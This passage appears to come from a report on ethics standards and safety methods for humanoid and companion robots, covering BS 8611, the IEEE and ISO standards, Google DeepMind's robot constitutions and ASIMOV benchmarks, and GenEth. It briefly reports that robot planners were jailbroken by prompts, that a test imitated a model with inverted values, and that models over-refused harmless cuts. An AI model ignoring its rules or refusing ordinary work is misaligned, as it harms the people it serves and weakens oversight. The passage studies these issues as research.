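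These results might justify a low rating for a robot that gives two lessons a week. They are a poor guide to a companion that shares an isolated person's home for years, because the exposure is much greater and the participants were healthy people living independently. A cautious team would rate Ari's risk as medium or high, though Winfield and Winkle call the whole process subjective and note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much.

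Next, the team looks for mitigations. For the teddy bear, Winfield and Winkle suggest a chatbot that avoids phrases like "I like you". They also suggest limiting playing time by having the bear announce that it needs to sleep. These two ideas conflict, because a bear that claims to need sleep gives the child another reason to think it is alive. A plain message that playtime is over would avoid the problem.

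A robot's appearance can create a similar conflict. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) used BS 8611 to assess a robot for turning and holding bedridden patients. To prevent deception, they required that the robot's humanlike design be limited. But nurses in their focus groups feared that a machine that looked like a factory arm would frighten patients, and suggested giving the robot a name and a less industrial look.

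For Ari, a team could cap daily offers, word each one plainly, and have the robot show the user how to place the call. The offer to call a relative is itself a partial mitigation because it directs the user towards another person.

Finally, the team checks whether the mitigations work. Nielsen and colleagues assigned a method to each requirement: hardware or software tests for the robot's functions and design, legal assessment for personal data, and user validation where people's own experience matters. Engineers could search thousands of simulated conversations with Ari for phrases that suggest feelings. Finding out whether users still think of Ari as a friend would require interviewing them after they had lived with it for months. If many still do, the maker has to decide whether to sell the robot anyway, since BS 8611 is voluntary.

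This process sets limits on the robot's speech, schedule and casing, and the maker's risk table records the reasons for them. Winfield and Winkle also rated as high the risk that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no record of its actions. This hazard was not on the BS 8611 list, so they added it. They proposed a secure recorder that stores the last few hours, which would help an investigator explain a fall but would miss most of the evidence about a dependence that grew over a year.

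### What the IEEE standards require of designers

BS 8611 starts from what a designer should avoid. Nielsen and colleagues found it less useful for picturing a desirable future or identifying opportunities. Under IEEE 7000, designers start from what people value. They identify everyone the system will affect, ask what matters to them, and rank the answers, drawing on ethical theories about consequences, duties and character. They then turn each important value into requirements that engineers can build and test.

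With Ari, residents might say they value independence. The team could turn this into a requirement that Ari not take over tasks the resident can still do, and then into a feature that makes Ari wait for the resident to try the call before offering help. The team keeps a record that links the feature to the value, so a later engineer who wants to remove the delay can see why it exists. The process does not settle which value should take priority. If a daughter wants constant monitoring and her father wants privacy, two firms could both follow IEEE 7000 and build different robots.

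IEEE 7001 makes transparency measurable, with separate scales for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert advisers. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system behaves, such as a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 requires this material to be interactive. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

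A designer can use these scales to set a target for each group, and a buyer can put the targets in a contract. The scales fit robots with language models less well, because a language model's explanations can be unreliable, and a tester would have to compare those explanations with the robot's internal records.

IEEE 7007 is more abstract. It is a set of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define terms and their logical relations precisely enough for a computer to process. They cover norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. Developers still have to choose the norms, but with a shared vocabulary, one company's planner and another company's monitoring program could both represent the filming of a visitor as a particular agent's violation of a privacy norm.

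IEEE approved all three standards in 2021. Its standards last ten years, so these run until 2031 unless IEEE replaces or withdraws them sooner. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022.

IEEE's project on human-robot interaction, P7017, is active but has not yet produced a standard. It grew out of a study group that its chair led in 2021 and 2022, according to an interview published by IEEE, which authorised the project in December 2022. The *Recommended Practice for Design-Centered Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) and Governance* will describe "compliance by design" for socially assistive robots, in which developers build legal and ethical rules into the robot from the start. The planned text includes ways to measure behaviour, methods for representing legal rules, and example cases.

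A newer IEEE project, authorised in June 2026, deals more directly with robot friends. P7027, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, covers robots that interact repeatedly with people in homes, schools and care. Its subjects include emotional dependence, one-sided bonds, confusion between a robot and a human caregiver, and the replacement of human relationships. China's proposed standard covers some of the same subjects, but P7027 will be a recommended practice, so firms may choose not to follow it.

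### What the IEEE study group found missing

The IEEE humanoid study group worked for 18 months to produce what its leader, Prather, describes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* as a roadmap for future standards. The group found that nobody could reliably tell which existing standards apply to a given humanoid, because there is no shared classification of robots. It also found large gaps in the standards for stability and interaction with people.

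Prather and Keller regard stability as the biggest obstacle. Existing tests for industrial mobile robots check whether a shifting load tips the machine over. There is no standard way to measure the stability of a robot that stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, or to test how well it does so on uneven ground or after a push. The group wants ASTM, an American standards organisation, and IEEE to develop these measures and tests, which ISO and IEC would then use to set minimum safety levels.

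The group had less evidence for its work on interaction. It drew on 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople, and on interviews with 12 people in the United States who were not engineers. The interviewees wanted robots with empathy, natural eye contact and real rapport. But a robot with these qualities would increase the risk of emotional dependence, which the group lists among the main risks of humanoids that support elderly or disabled people.

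The group recommends that a robot's appearance match its real abilities, since most respondents thought a humanlike look makes people overestimate what a robot can do. Matching the two would help a user who wrongly trusts a robot to catch her, but it would do little for a user who knows what the robot can do and is attached to it anyway.

The group also notes that people in some cultures would expect a robot to ask before touching them deliberately, or to apologise after touching them by accident, and that general-purpose humanoids should take such customs into account. But it considers research on physical contact too new for firm recommendations. China's drafters plan to require active consent to intimate contact without waiting for that research.

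### ISO's standard for robots that can fall

An emergency stop makes a factory arm safe by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to address this problem. It will apply to machines that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Franklin explains that the committee chose this category because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

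ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries take part. The text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, and the experts aim to publish it around May 2028.

The standard covers only physical safety, and only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that carries boxes in a closed warehouse could meet every requirement, and its maker could then sell the same model as a home companion without having tested it in a home under this standard. BSI also counts physical hazards as ethical hazards, and a rule against crushing people is part of a robot's moral code. But ISO 25785-1 will not cover deception, consent to touch or emotional dependence.

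Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482 on personal care robots, which ISO was revising in 2025. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the standard covers hazards including battery charging, robot motion and wrong autonomous decisions, but no ethical hazards.

Ethics has only a small place in ISO's other work on robots. ISO's robotics committee has working groups on subjects from vocabulary to energy use, but none has ethics in its name. ISO's draft *Humanoid robot datasets* includes privacy requirements for the data that developers use to train and test humanoids. Another ISO committee has begun *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent*, which will offer general principles without detailed requirements. Its published scope does not mention ethics. The clearest exception is ISO's adopted version of IEEE 7000, which applies to all kinds of systems.

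### Who takes part and who follows the standards

ISO's robotics committee has 33 participating member countries and works with four outside organisations, which are euRobotics, IEEE, the International Federation of Robotics and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. None of the four represents patients, care workers or consumers. National delegations may include such people, but taking part is expensive. The group on balancing robots, for example, met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul in its first year.

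The expense can be worthwhile for a company. Novanta, a components supplier that belongs to the group, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that members get an early view of market expectations and regulation, and help to shape the standard. A nurse who spent several days debating draft wording would gain no such commercial advantage.

BSI and IEEE are somewhat more open. BSI brought in ethicists and philosophers as well as manufacturers, engineers, academics and safety experts to write BS 8611, and it accepts comments on its drafts. IEEE recruits through public invitations, such as its *Call for Participation* for P7017. Both still depend on people who know the project exists and have time to volunteer.

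The people who apply a standard can repeat the committee's omissions. All five participants in the Ari workshop co-wrote the paper. They wanted a method that the public could use, but had not yet tried it with the public. Nielsen and colleagues consulted 16 nurses, four patients and four relatives about a robotic lifting aid, and heard different concerns. When the nurses chose the most important issues, safety got ten mentions and the effort of using the robot eight, while privacy and human relationships got one each. Six of the eight patients and relatives raised the effect on staffing. People had little reason to worry about becoming attached to a lifting aid, but a committee of engineers and philosophers might well have ranked the issues differently.

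The evidence that firms follow these documents is weak. The applications of BS 8611 described here are a university workshop, a research project and an imaginary teddy bear. Six years after its publication, Nielsen and colleagues knew of no published empirical account of its use in nursing or health care. Some makers may use it privately, but the guide doesn't allow claims of compliance, so there are no certificates to count. Companies will have a stronger reason to follow ISO 25785-1 once it is published, because factory owners and insurers can ask for proof that a robot meets it. Companies currently face the least commercial pressure to follow the standards that deal with a robot's manners and relationships.

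Supporters of voluntary standards stress flexibility. Novanta says the balancing-robot group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers find the best technical way to achieve them, so that the standard does not block advances in AI control. Franklin adds that countries can adopt the same ISO standard, so companies don't have to redesign for each market, and that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. These are real advantages, and a team using BS 8611 can also treat a hug and a bed bath differently without waiting for an official definition of intimate contact. But legislators can write laws around outcomes too. And when a standard is voluntary, a firm that makes its companion robot less affectionate for ethical reasons may lose customers to one that does not.

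The argument about speed is less convincing. Franklin calls three years fast for a standard, but China's ministry started on its mandatory standard a year and a half later and may finish the text at about the same time. BSI published the new edition of BS 8611 only five months after the draft revision, but by then the old edition was almost seven years old. P7017 has run for four years without a published standard.

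An industry group can move faster by writing its own code. The Russian AI Alliance, an association of technology companies, did this with its *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots*, a supplement to its code of ethics for AI. The principles apply to civilian robots that look and behave much like people. The alliance presents them as self-regulation, and companies join by signing. The public list of signatories, six so far, at least shows who has made a commitment, which BS 8611 does not.

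## Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

Standards guide the people who design a robot, but an AI developer can also give written limits to the model that plans the robot's actions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this in January 2024 with AutoRT, in which a language model controlling robots checked its own plans against a "robot constitution". This was a list of hand-written rules, in ordinary language, about safety and what the robot's body could do.

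A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. Avoiding such hazards is called semantic safety, because the harm depends on what things mean in context. Nobody could write a rule by hand for every hazard of this kind. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had AI models write the rules instead.

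### From a photograph to a rule

The process started with video of everyday tasks, recorded by one-armed mobile robots and by people wearing cameras on their heads. These scenes were harmless, and staging dangerous ones with real robots and children would have been irresponsible. So Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, proposed how to make the scene in a frame risky. An image generator, Imagen 3, then made the change. In one case, it added a chainsaw to a table with a fruit bowl on it.

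Gemini next invented roles for a robot in the scene and wrote neutral, desirable and undesirable instructions for each role. A robot butler clearing up after a family meal should put the chainsaw away in a drawer, not swing it around. A demolition robot may pick it up and cut through the table's leg. In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, including "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

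The process produces far too many rules to use directly. The team tried taking a random sample, and also had a model summarise 765 rules into a 306-line document arranged by theme. The method that worked best goes through the rules one at a time and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover the point and the new rule creates no ethical conflict. Specific rules can drop out at this stage. A 32-rule constitution that the team published has no rule about chainsaws, and the closest it comes is telling robots to handle objects with care and to put safety first around people.

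A model then amends the rules. It generates a situation in which obeying a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended version lets the robot minimise harm. The chainsaw rule, taken literally, would stop a robot from ever pruning a tree, because a tree is a living being. An amendment might limit the rule to people and animals, and the next situation might be a rescue robot cutting through wreckage around a trapped driver. The team found that after ten rounds the rules tended to be general and wordy.

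Finally, people review the text and can change it. A factory might add a rule that robots freeze whenever a person is near. A hospital would need robots that keep working beside people. Sermanet and colleagues insist that humans have the final say, but in practice this depends on how long the text is. A ward manager could read 32 sentences in a few minutes and object to some. The constitution with the highest score is about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and few people would check it closely.

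Models generated the rules, but Google's researchers chose the videos, models and prompts, and these choices affected the result. One of the 32 rules is about keeping the wrong items out of compost bins, which probably reflects where the videos were filmed. The list has nothing on privacy, intimate touch or emotional dependence. Emotional dependence can develop gradually, as when a widow slowly stops calling her friends, so a single photograph can't show it the way it can show a knife near a hand.

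Another set of constitutions came from Gemini's recall of 824 works of science fiction, where robots often lie to people and control them. These constitutions forbid manipulating users and exploiting vulnerable people, which also concern China's ministries. A company writing a constitution for a companion robot would do better to start from accounts of relationships than from pictures of kitchens.

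### How a model checks an action

To check an action, a model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the robot's role and the instruction that the robot is about to carry out. It must decide whether the instruction directly violates the constitution, give a reason, cite the rule and propose a correction.

In one example, a robot chef is about to leave a kitchen with the stove on. Gemini found a violation, cited a rule about fire and electrical hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. An accident investigator could use this record to see which rule the model cited and who had approved it, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

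The check works only on actions described in words. If the model approves "hand the cup to the child", it doesn't control how fast the arm moves.

Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" between the planner and the robot's motors, which would check every instruction and everything the robot says, but they did not build the full system. Keeping the checker separate makes sense, since researchers have used prompts to get the language models in commercial robots to take dangerous actions. *LEASH* (2026) describes a robot safety layer that developers can add to nearly any planning model. The layer has three gates, which use the same safety policy as the planner.

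### What the scores measure

The team tested its constitutions on a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. The scores come from the validation part, which contains 2,273 instructions. Most are from the edited images, and others are from photographs the researchers took, reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments, invented dilemmas and science fiction. People supplied 1,140 labels marking instructions as desirable or undesirable. The alignment rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the human label, so guessing would score about 50%.

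Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the instructions in two modes. In normal mode, it received the question unchanged. In reversed mode, which was meant to imitate a model whose values have gone wrong, the prompt also told it to swap its sense of good and bad, but to follow its constitution strictly if it had one. The average is the mean of the two scores.

| Text given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
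|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Do what a good person would do", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

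The best generated constitution beats having no constitution by 25.7 points on average. The difference is 47.3 points in the reversed mode and 4.1 points in normal mode.

The comparison in reversed mode is also uneven, because the team asked two different questions. Without a constitution, the model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable. It had just been told to swap good and bad, so it would get most answers wrong if it obeyed. A model that reversed every verdict would have scored 16.4%. With a constitution, the model had to decide whether the instruction broke the rules, which is closer to a test of reading comprehension. A rule against leaving a fenced area, for example, can be applied the same way whether the model's values are good or bad. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this difference put the model without a constitution at a disadvantage.

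Comparing the constitutions with each other is fairer. Asimov's three sentences score 75.1%, nine points below a text about 800 times as long. In normal mode, a brief appeal to what a good person would do scores slightly higher than the best generated constitution. This experiment gives little reason to prefer a very long list for a model that is working properly.

The argument for the long list is that it might still work if the model's own values failed. The reversed mode is weak evidence for this, because the prompt ordered the model to obey its constitution. A model whose values had really failed might ignore the constitution.

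Amending helped some constitutions and harmed others. The average score for the 32-rule constitution generated from images rose from 68.7% to 81.3% after ten rounds. The average for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and to 67.7% after ten, with lower scores in both modes. One likely reason is that the amendments added appeals to judgement, such as minimising harm, which a model that has swapped good and bad will apply badly.

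Before any amendment, the 32 generated rules scored lower than Asimov's laws. In normal mode, they also scored lower than having no constitution, at 79.1% against 83.6%. A model that judges strictly by a list of rules will accept a harmful instruction if no rule forbids it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the top score. Gemini wrote the rules, many of the questions and the first version of the answers, and then acted as judge. People checked and corrected the answers, but the choice of dangers had already come from Gemini. Of the 1,140 human labels, 789 are for the edited images, and the team admits that a reader can often judge those instructions without looking at the picture. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the winner's score is probably due in part to luck. On the injury questions alone, a six-rule constitution had the highest reported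 score, 94.7%.

### The banana and the egg

The team also tested a constitution live. They connected Gemini to a video call as a "constitution officer" that watched a tabletop through a participant's camera. The participant asked about using the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board, so Gemini had to identify both from the video. When they were a knife and a banana, it correctly found no violation. When a hand replaced the banana, it put the probability of a violation at 92%, cited a rule against harming living things, and proposed removing the hand from the board.

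In another trial, the model flagged cutting the banana as a violation of the constitution's rule about fragile items, because it classified the banana as fragile. The rule is meant to protect things people want to keep whole, but its wording doesn't include that purpose, so the model has to infer it. An exception for food would then require another exception for cases such as a wedding cake that the robot is carrying to the table.

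The model also rejected cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers do not count this as a failure, since some people think it is wrong to use animals for food. The classification was probably mistaken, because most eggs sold for eating are unfertilised, but correcting it would not settle the moral question. A vegan household might want its robot to refuse to cook eggs, while another family would return a robot that refused. More common sense would solve the problem with the banana, but someone has to choose whose view on eggs the robot will follow.

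Engineers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using numbers. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid whose prompt contains rules with exact thresholds. For example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its top speed when a person is less than a metre away, and it must stop if the camera disconnects. Rules like these leave little to interpret, but they work only for things that a sensor can measure, which excludes questions such as whether an egg is acceptable food.

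Anthropic, another AI developer, relies more on reasons. The new constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model that has learned why people protect fragile things is more likely to recognize that a cook wants the banana in pieces. However, an inspector can check a verdict more easily against a numbered rule than against an explanation. The choice between rules and reasons matters for robots too, because developers can already use Claude to control them, according to *LEASH*.

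### Why the researchers reject a universal constitution

Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend a single constitution for all robots. Laws, cultures and workplaces differ, and a rule sensible in one place can be useless in another. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would make a household robot almost helpless, but a health-care institution might want a human supervisor present at all times.

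Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that a perfect constitution is possible, because nobody can foresee every situation or all the long-term effects of an action. A very general rule, such as doing what is best for humanity, avoids the need to list cases, but a robot could follow it in ways that harm particular people. The model therefore needs enough common sense to interpret its constitution.

The researchers favor writing a constitution over relying on a model's common sense because models differ in what they know, and the small, fast models suited to robots may know less about safety. A shared text holds different models to the same rules. People can also read it, argue about it and change it without retraining the models. These seem to be better reasons for having a constitution than the test scores, since they would hold even if the scores had shown no gain.

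The team suggests that people could vote on which actions are desirable. Rules with very broad support could form a common core, and each group could add its own. The team did not collect votes from different countries and kinds of workplace, and expects that each organisation using a constitution will have to do this for itself. A large hospital might manage this, but a family with a new robot almost certainly would not, and would probably use the constitution supplied with it.

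Local choice also has limits, because a robot can affect people outside the group that chose its rules. A household could vote to let its robot film every visitor, for example, without giving the visitors a say. Privacy law would still apply to them, and so could a mandatory standard like the one China proposes. A household's constitution can add to those protections but shouldn't be able to remove them.

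### Gemini Robotics 2 and the newer tests

After the constitutions, Google's published safety work moved towards limits that depend on a particular robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. It tests whether models recognise how badly someone could be hurt, notice danger developing in a video, and obey limits written for a specific machine. For example, a prompt might give the robot's lifting limits as 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both, and the model must point out which objects in a picture the robot may pick up.

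The team also trained models to reason explicitly about such limits before answering. Google's researchers and models wrote the generated constitutions, but with this approach Google trains a model to obey limits in general, and the developer who uses the model can write the limits for a particular robot.

This arrangement depends on how reliably the model follows its instructions. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that every leading model tested on ASIMOV-2.0 broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figure is a poor guide to current performance, but it shows why a maker should not have relied on a sentence in a prompt to keep a heavy load away from a person's foot.

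Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Its action model can control the whole body of a humanoid such as Apollo 2, made by the American company Apptronik. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans the steps and calls the action model to carry them out.

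The release came with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner as a supervisor. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists the four abilities it covers: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person when something is unclear. Google gives the detailed evaluations in a separate safety technical report. The last ability would have been useful in the banana trial. A planner that isn't sure whether it may cut something can ask the cook, but it shouldn't ask before every cut.

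Hansen and Xu also found that the new planner stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. A safety engineer would want to know how often it fails to stop. Google DeepMind's general page on robot safety, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, cautions that a similar feature in the company's earlier 1.5 models was research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The page compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. On this view, a planner that usually stops for people is a useful extra safeguard, but the robot still needs a conventional safety controller underneath.

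The four abilities in ASIMOV-Agentic concern doing tasks safely, not whether a robot deceives its owner or encourages dependence. Google's general content policies for Gemini cover harmful speech by the planner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card that summarises the planner's uses and limits, reports that the planner complies with these policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it is based on. Rules that Google wrote for a general-purpose AI model therefore also limit what a humanoid may say in someone's home.

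### Whether any released model has a constitution

There is no public evidence that Google has released a robot model that checks its actions against a constitution. The announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, the developers' introduction and the planner's model card do not mention a constitution. Sermanet and colleagues wrote that their texts were for research only and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

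The role of constitutions in training is less clear. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises the safety work on an earlier Gemini Robotics model as ASIMOV tests combined with constitutions and safety training. Google may have used constitutions to produce training examples for its models. In that case the rules would have influenced the robot's behaviour, but its owner would not have a list to read or amend, which the researchers claimed was the main advantage of constitutions.

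The longest constitutions are also less practical to use in a product. The top-scoring one would take up more than half of the planner's 128,000-token limit, assuming roughly four characters per token (the unit in which models process text). It would slow down every decision, and Google designed the planner to respond within a second. The 32 science-fiction rules are about a twenty-fourth as long, score only two points lower on the benchmark, and would be far easier to fit in.

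Other people can still use the published texts. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study that tested robot planners, gave every model a safety constitution with lines identical to rules in Google's generated 64-rule list. That was also an experiment, but nothing prevents a start-up from copying the same list into a product. The start-up would have to notice and fix a rule requiring consent "before performing any actions", which, taken literally, would make the robot ask permission before picking up a spoon.

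### Google's model in Apptronik's robot

Suppose a care home wants an Apollo 2 that never lifts a resident without a nurse present. Google could train the planner to refuse. Apptronik could fit a controller that stops the arms when they carry a load as heavy as a person. The developer of the care home's application could write the limit into the prompt or leave out the function that lifts people.

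The last option is stronger than it may seem. Hansen and Xu explain that developers declare the robot's controls as tools that the planner can call. If the only tools are for walking and fetching small objects, the planner has no direct way to lift anyone, whatever a resident or relative asks. The developer who chooses the tools therefore sets part of the robot's moral code, perhaps without thinking of it that way. That developer could work for Apptronik, the care home or another firm.

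Google decides what the planner learns, which tests it must pass before release, and who gets the models. Any developer can use the planner, but only early-access partners can use the action model that moves Apollo 2. Apptronik decides how strong the motors are and which movements the robot's controllers allow. Google's announcement does not explain how the two companies settle disagreements, or which of them chooses the distance at which Apollo 2 stops for a person. If Google's planner allowed a movement that Apptronik's controller blocked, the movement should stay blocked, because the controller acts last.

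A limit can also be missing because each company expects the other to provide it. Google might assume that the robot maker will limit grip force, while the maker assumes that a model with good safety scores will grip gently. Testing the planner alone would not expose this gap, so someone has to test the complete robot where it will work.

Google's terms leave much of that work to the user. Under the model card, users must exercise discretion before using the robotics models in production, commercial or public settings. They must not use them for safety-critical work, including health care, transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. On its safety page, Google says that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that safe use is the user's responsibility.

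Under these terms, the care home should not use Google's planner to lift residents. Whether the terms allow use in a private home is less clear. A humanoid could foreseeably injure someone by falling over or dropping a pan, so a strict reading would exclude most occupied homes. Yet Parada presents the technology as a step towards robots that are useful in "our homes and workplaces". The terms may reflect how unfinished the models are, while the advertising may describe what Google hopes they will become. A buyer who has seen only the advertising could miss the restriction.

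The restriction governs where people may use the robot but does not change how it behaves, as with Figure's promise to keep its humanoids out of military work. The model card describes no mechanism that would stop the planner from working in a hospital. The restriction depends on users reading the terms and Google enforcing them, and an injured patient would not have been a party to the agreement.

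*ARC* proposes to fill part of this gap. It treats ASIMOV-Agentic as a necessary test of the model and proposes two layers for what the test does not cover, one to certify the complete robot and one to settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For the care home, someone would have to decide in advance whether this Apollo 2, with this software, may touch or lift residents there. At present, that decision could fall to whoever writes the prompt.

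## GenEth: an eldercare robot's principle learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, gave a robot its ethics as a set of numbers. Google DeepMind's robot constitutions, by contrast, are lists of sentences that a language model has to interpret. The Andersons collected cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action and wrote a program, GenEth, that finds a rule consistent with all of them. They tested the approach on Nao, a small humanoid that reminds people to take their medicine. They believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

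### Duties as numbers

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. Each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is weightier. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the duty that supports it the most important.

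They built an advice program, MedEthEx, to supply the missing procedure for one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx scores each action on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the health worker believes the decision is fully the patient's own. It scores +1 if something such as false information or an irrational fear seems to have shaped the decision. Trying again scores −1 because it pressures the patient without forcing the treatment.

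To compare two actions, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. In one training case, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm, −2 for good and +2 for autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicists judged accepting to be the better action, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3.

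| Training case | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refusal, because of false rumours, of a drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cancer patient in denial refuses chemotherapy that would add some months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Depressed man refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

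A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the results could not fit all four of these cases. If the weights are *h* for harm, *g* for good and *a* for autonomy, the religious refusal requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *g*), and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* to be greater than *a*. Together, these require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is possible only if *a* is negative, so that respecting a patient's wishes counts against an action. But the other two cases require *a* to be greater than *g* and 2*g* to be greater than *a*, which together make *a* positive.

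MedEthEx therefore learned minimum differences instead of weights. Under its rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The program learned this rule from four of the dilemma's 18 possible cases, and the rule also covers the other 14.

### How GenEth learns a rule

GenEth starts without any duties or scales and gets them from an ethicist, one case at a time. In MedEthEx, both were fixed from the start, which the Andersons admit biased what it could learn. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for a logical rule covering every positive example and no negative one.

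The rule, which the Andersons call a principle, is a set of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference between two actions for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. A minimum can be negative, so the preferable action can be somewhat worse on that duty.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe how the program finds the minimums:

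1. It sets every minimum to the lowest possible value. At this point the rule accepts any comparison, so every action counts as preferable to every other.
2. For each case the ethicist enters, it creates a mirror image in which the two actions change places. The finished rule must accept the case and reject the mirror image.
3. It raises the minimums step by step until the clause rejects all the mirror images.
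4. If the clause now rejects some of the real cases too, the program adds another clause to cover them, and continues until the rule accepts every real case.

The result is a loose rule that agrees with every judgment so far. It also gives answers in situations that nobody has judged, and the Andersons treat those answers as provisional.

### How one new case changes the rule

Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* works through the example of a robot that has reminded a patient to take a medicine. The patient refuses, and the robot must either notify an overseer, such as a doctor, or respect the refusal.

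The ethicist first enters a case in which missing the dose would harm the patient, and judges that the robot should notify. GenEth creates a duty to minimise harm, with a score of +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying.

In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the robot should respect the refusal. Notifying scores better on benefit, so that duty can't explain the judgment. GenEth asks what counts in favour of not notifying, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy. The program now prefers an action if it is:

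- at least 1 point better on harm; or
- no more than 1 point worse on harm and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

The ethicist then enters a case in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make debilitating symptoms vanish. Under the existing rule, the robot would respect the refusal, because doing so is no worse on harm and 2 points better on autonomy. The ethicist judges that the robot should notify, but this case has the same scores as the comfort case, and identical scores can't lead to opposite judgments. GenEth reports the contradiction and prompts the ethicist either to change a judgment or to find a difference between the cases.

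The ethicist widens the scale for benefit, so that notifying now scores +2 and not notifying scores −2. Notifying is then 4 points better on benefit and 2 points worse on autonomy. The new rule prefers an action if it is:

- at least 1 point better on harm; or
- at least 3 points better on benefit; or
- no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

The minimum difference in benefit is 3 because notifying was better by 2 points in the comfort case and was still wrong. The robot will now report a refusal if the patient would lose a large benefit, and respect it if the patient would lose a small one. If the difference is exactly 3, both actions satisfy a clause and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. The ethicist had not judged a case like that.

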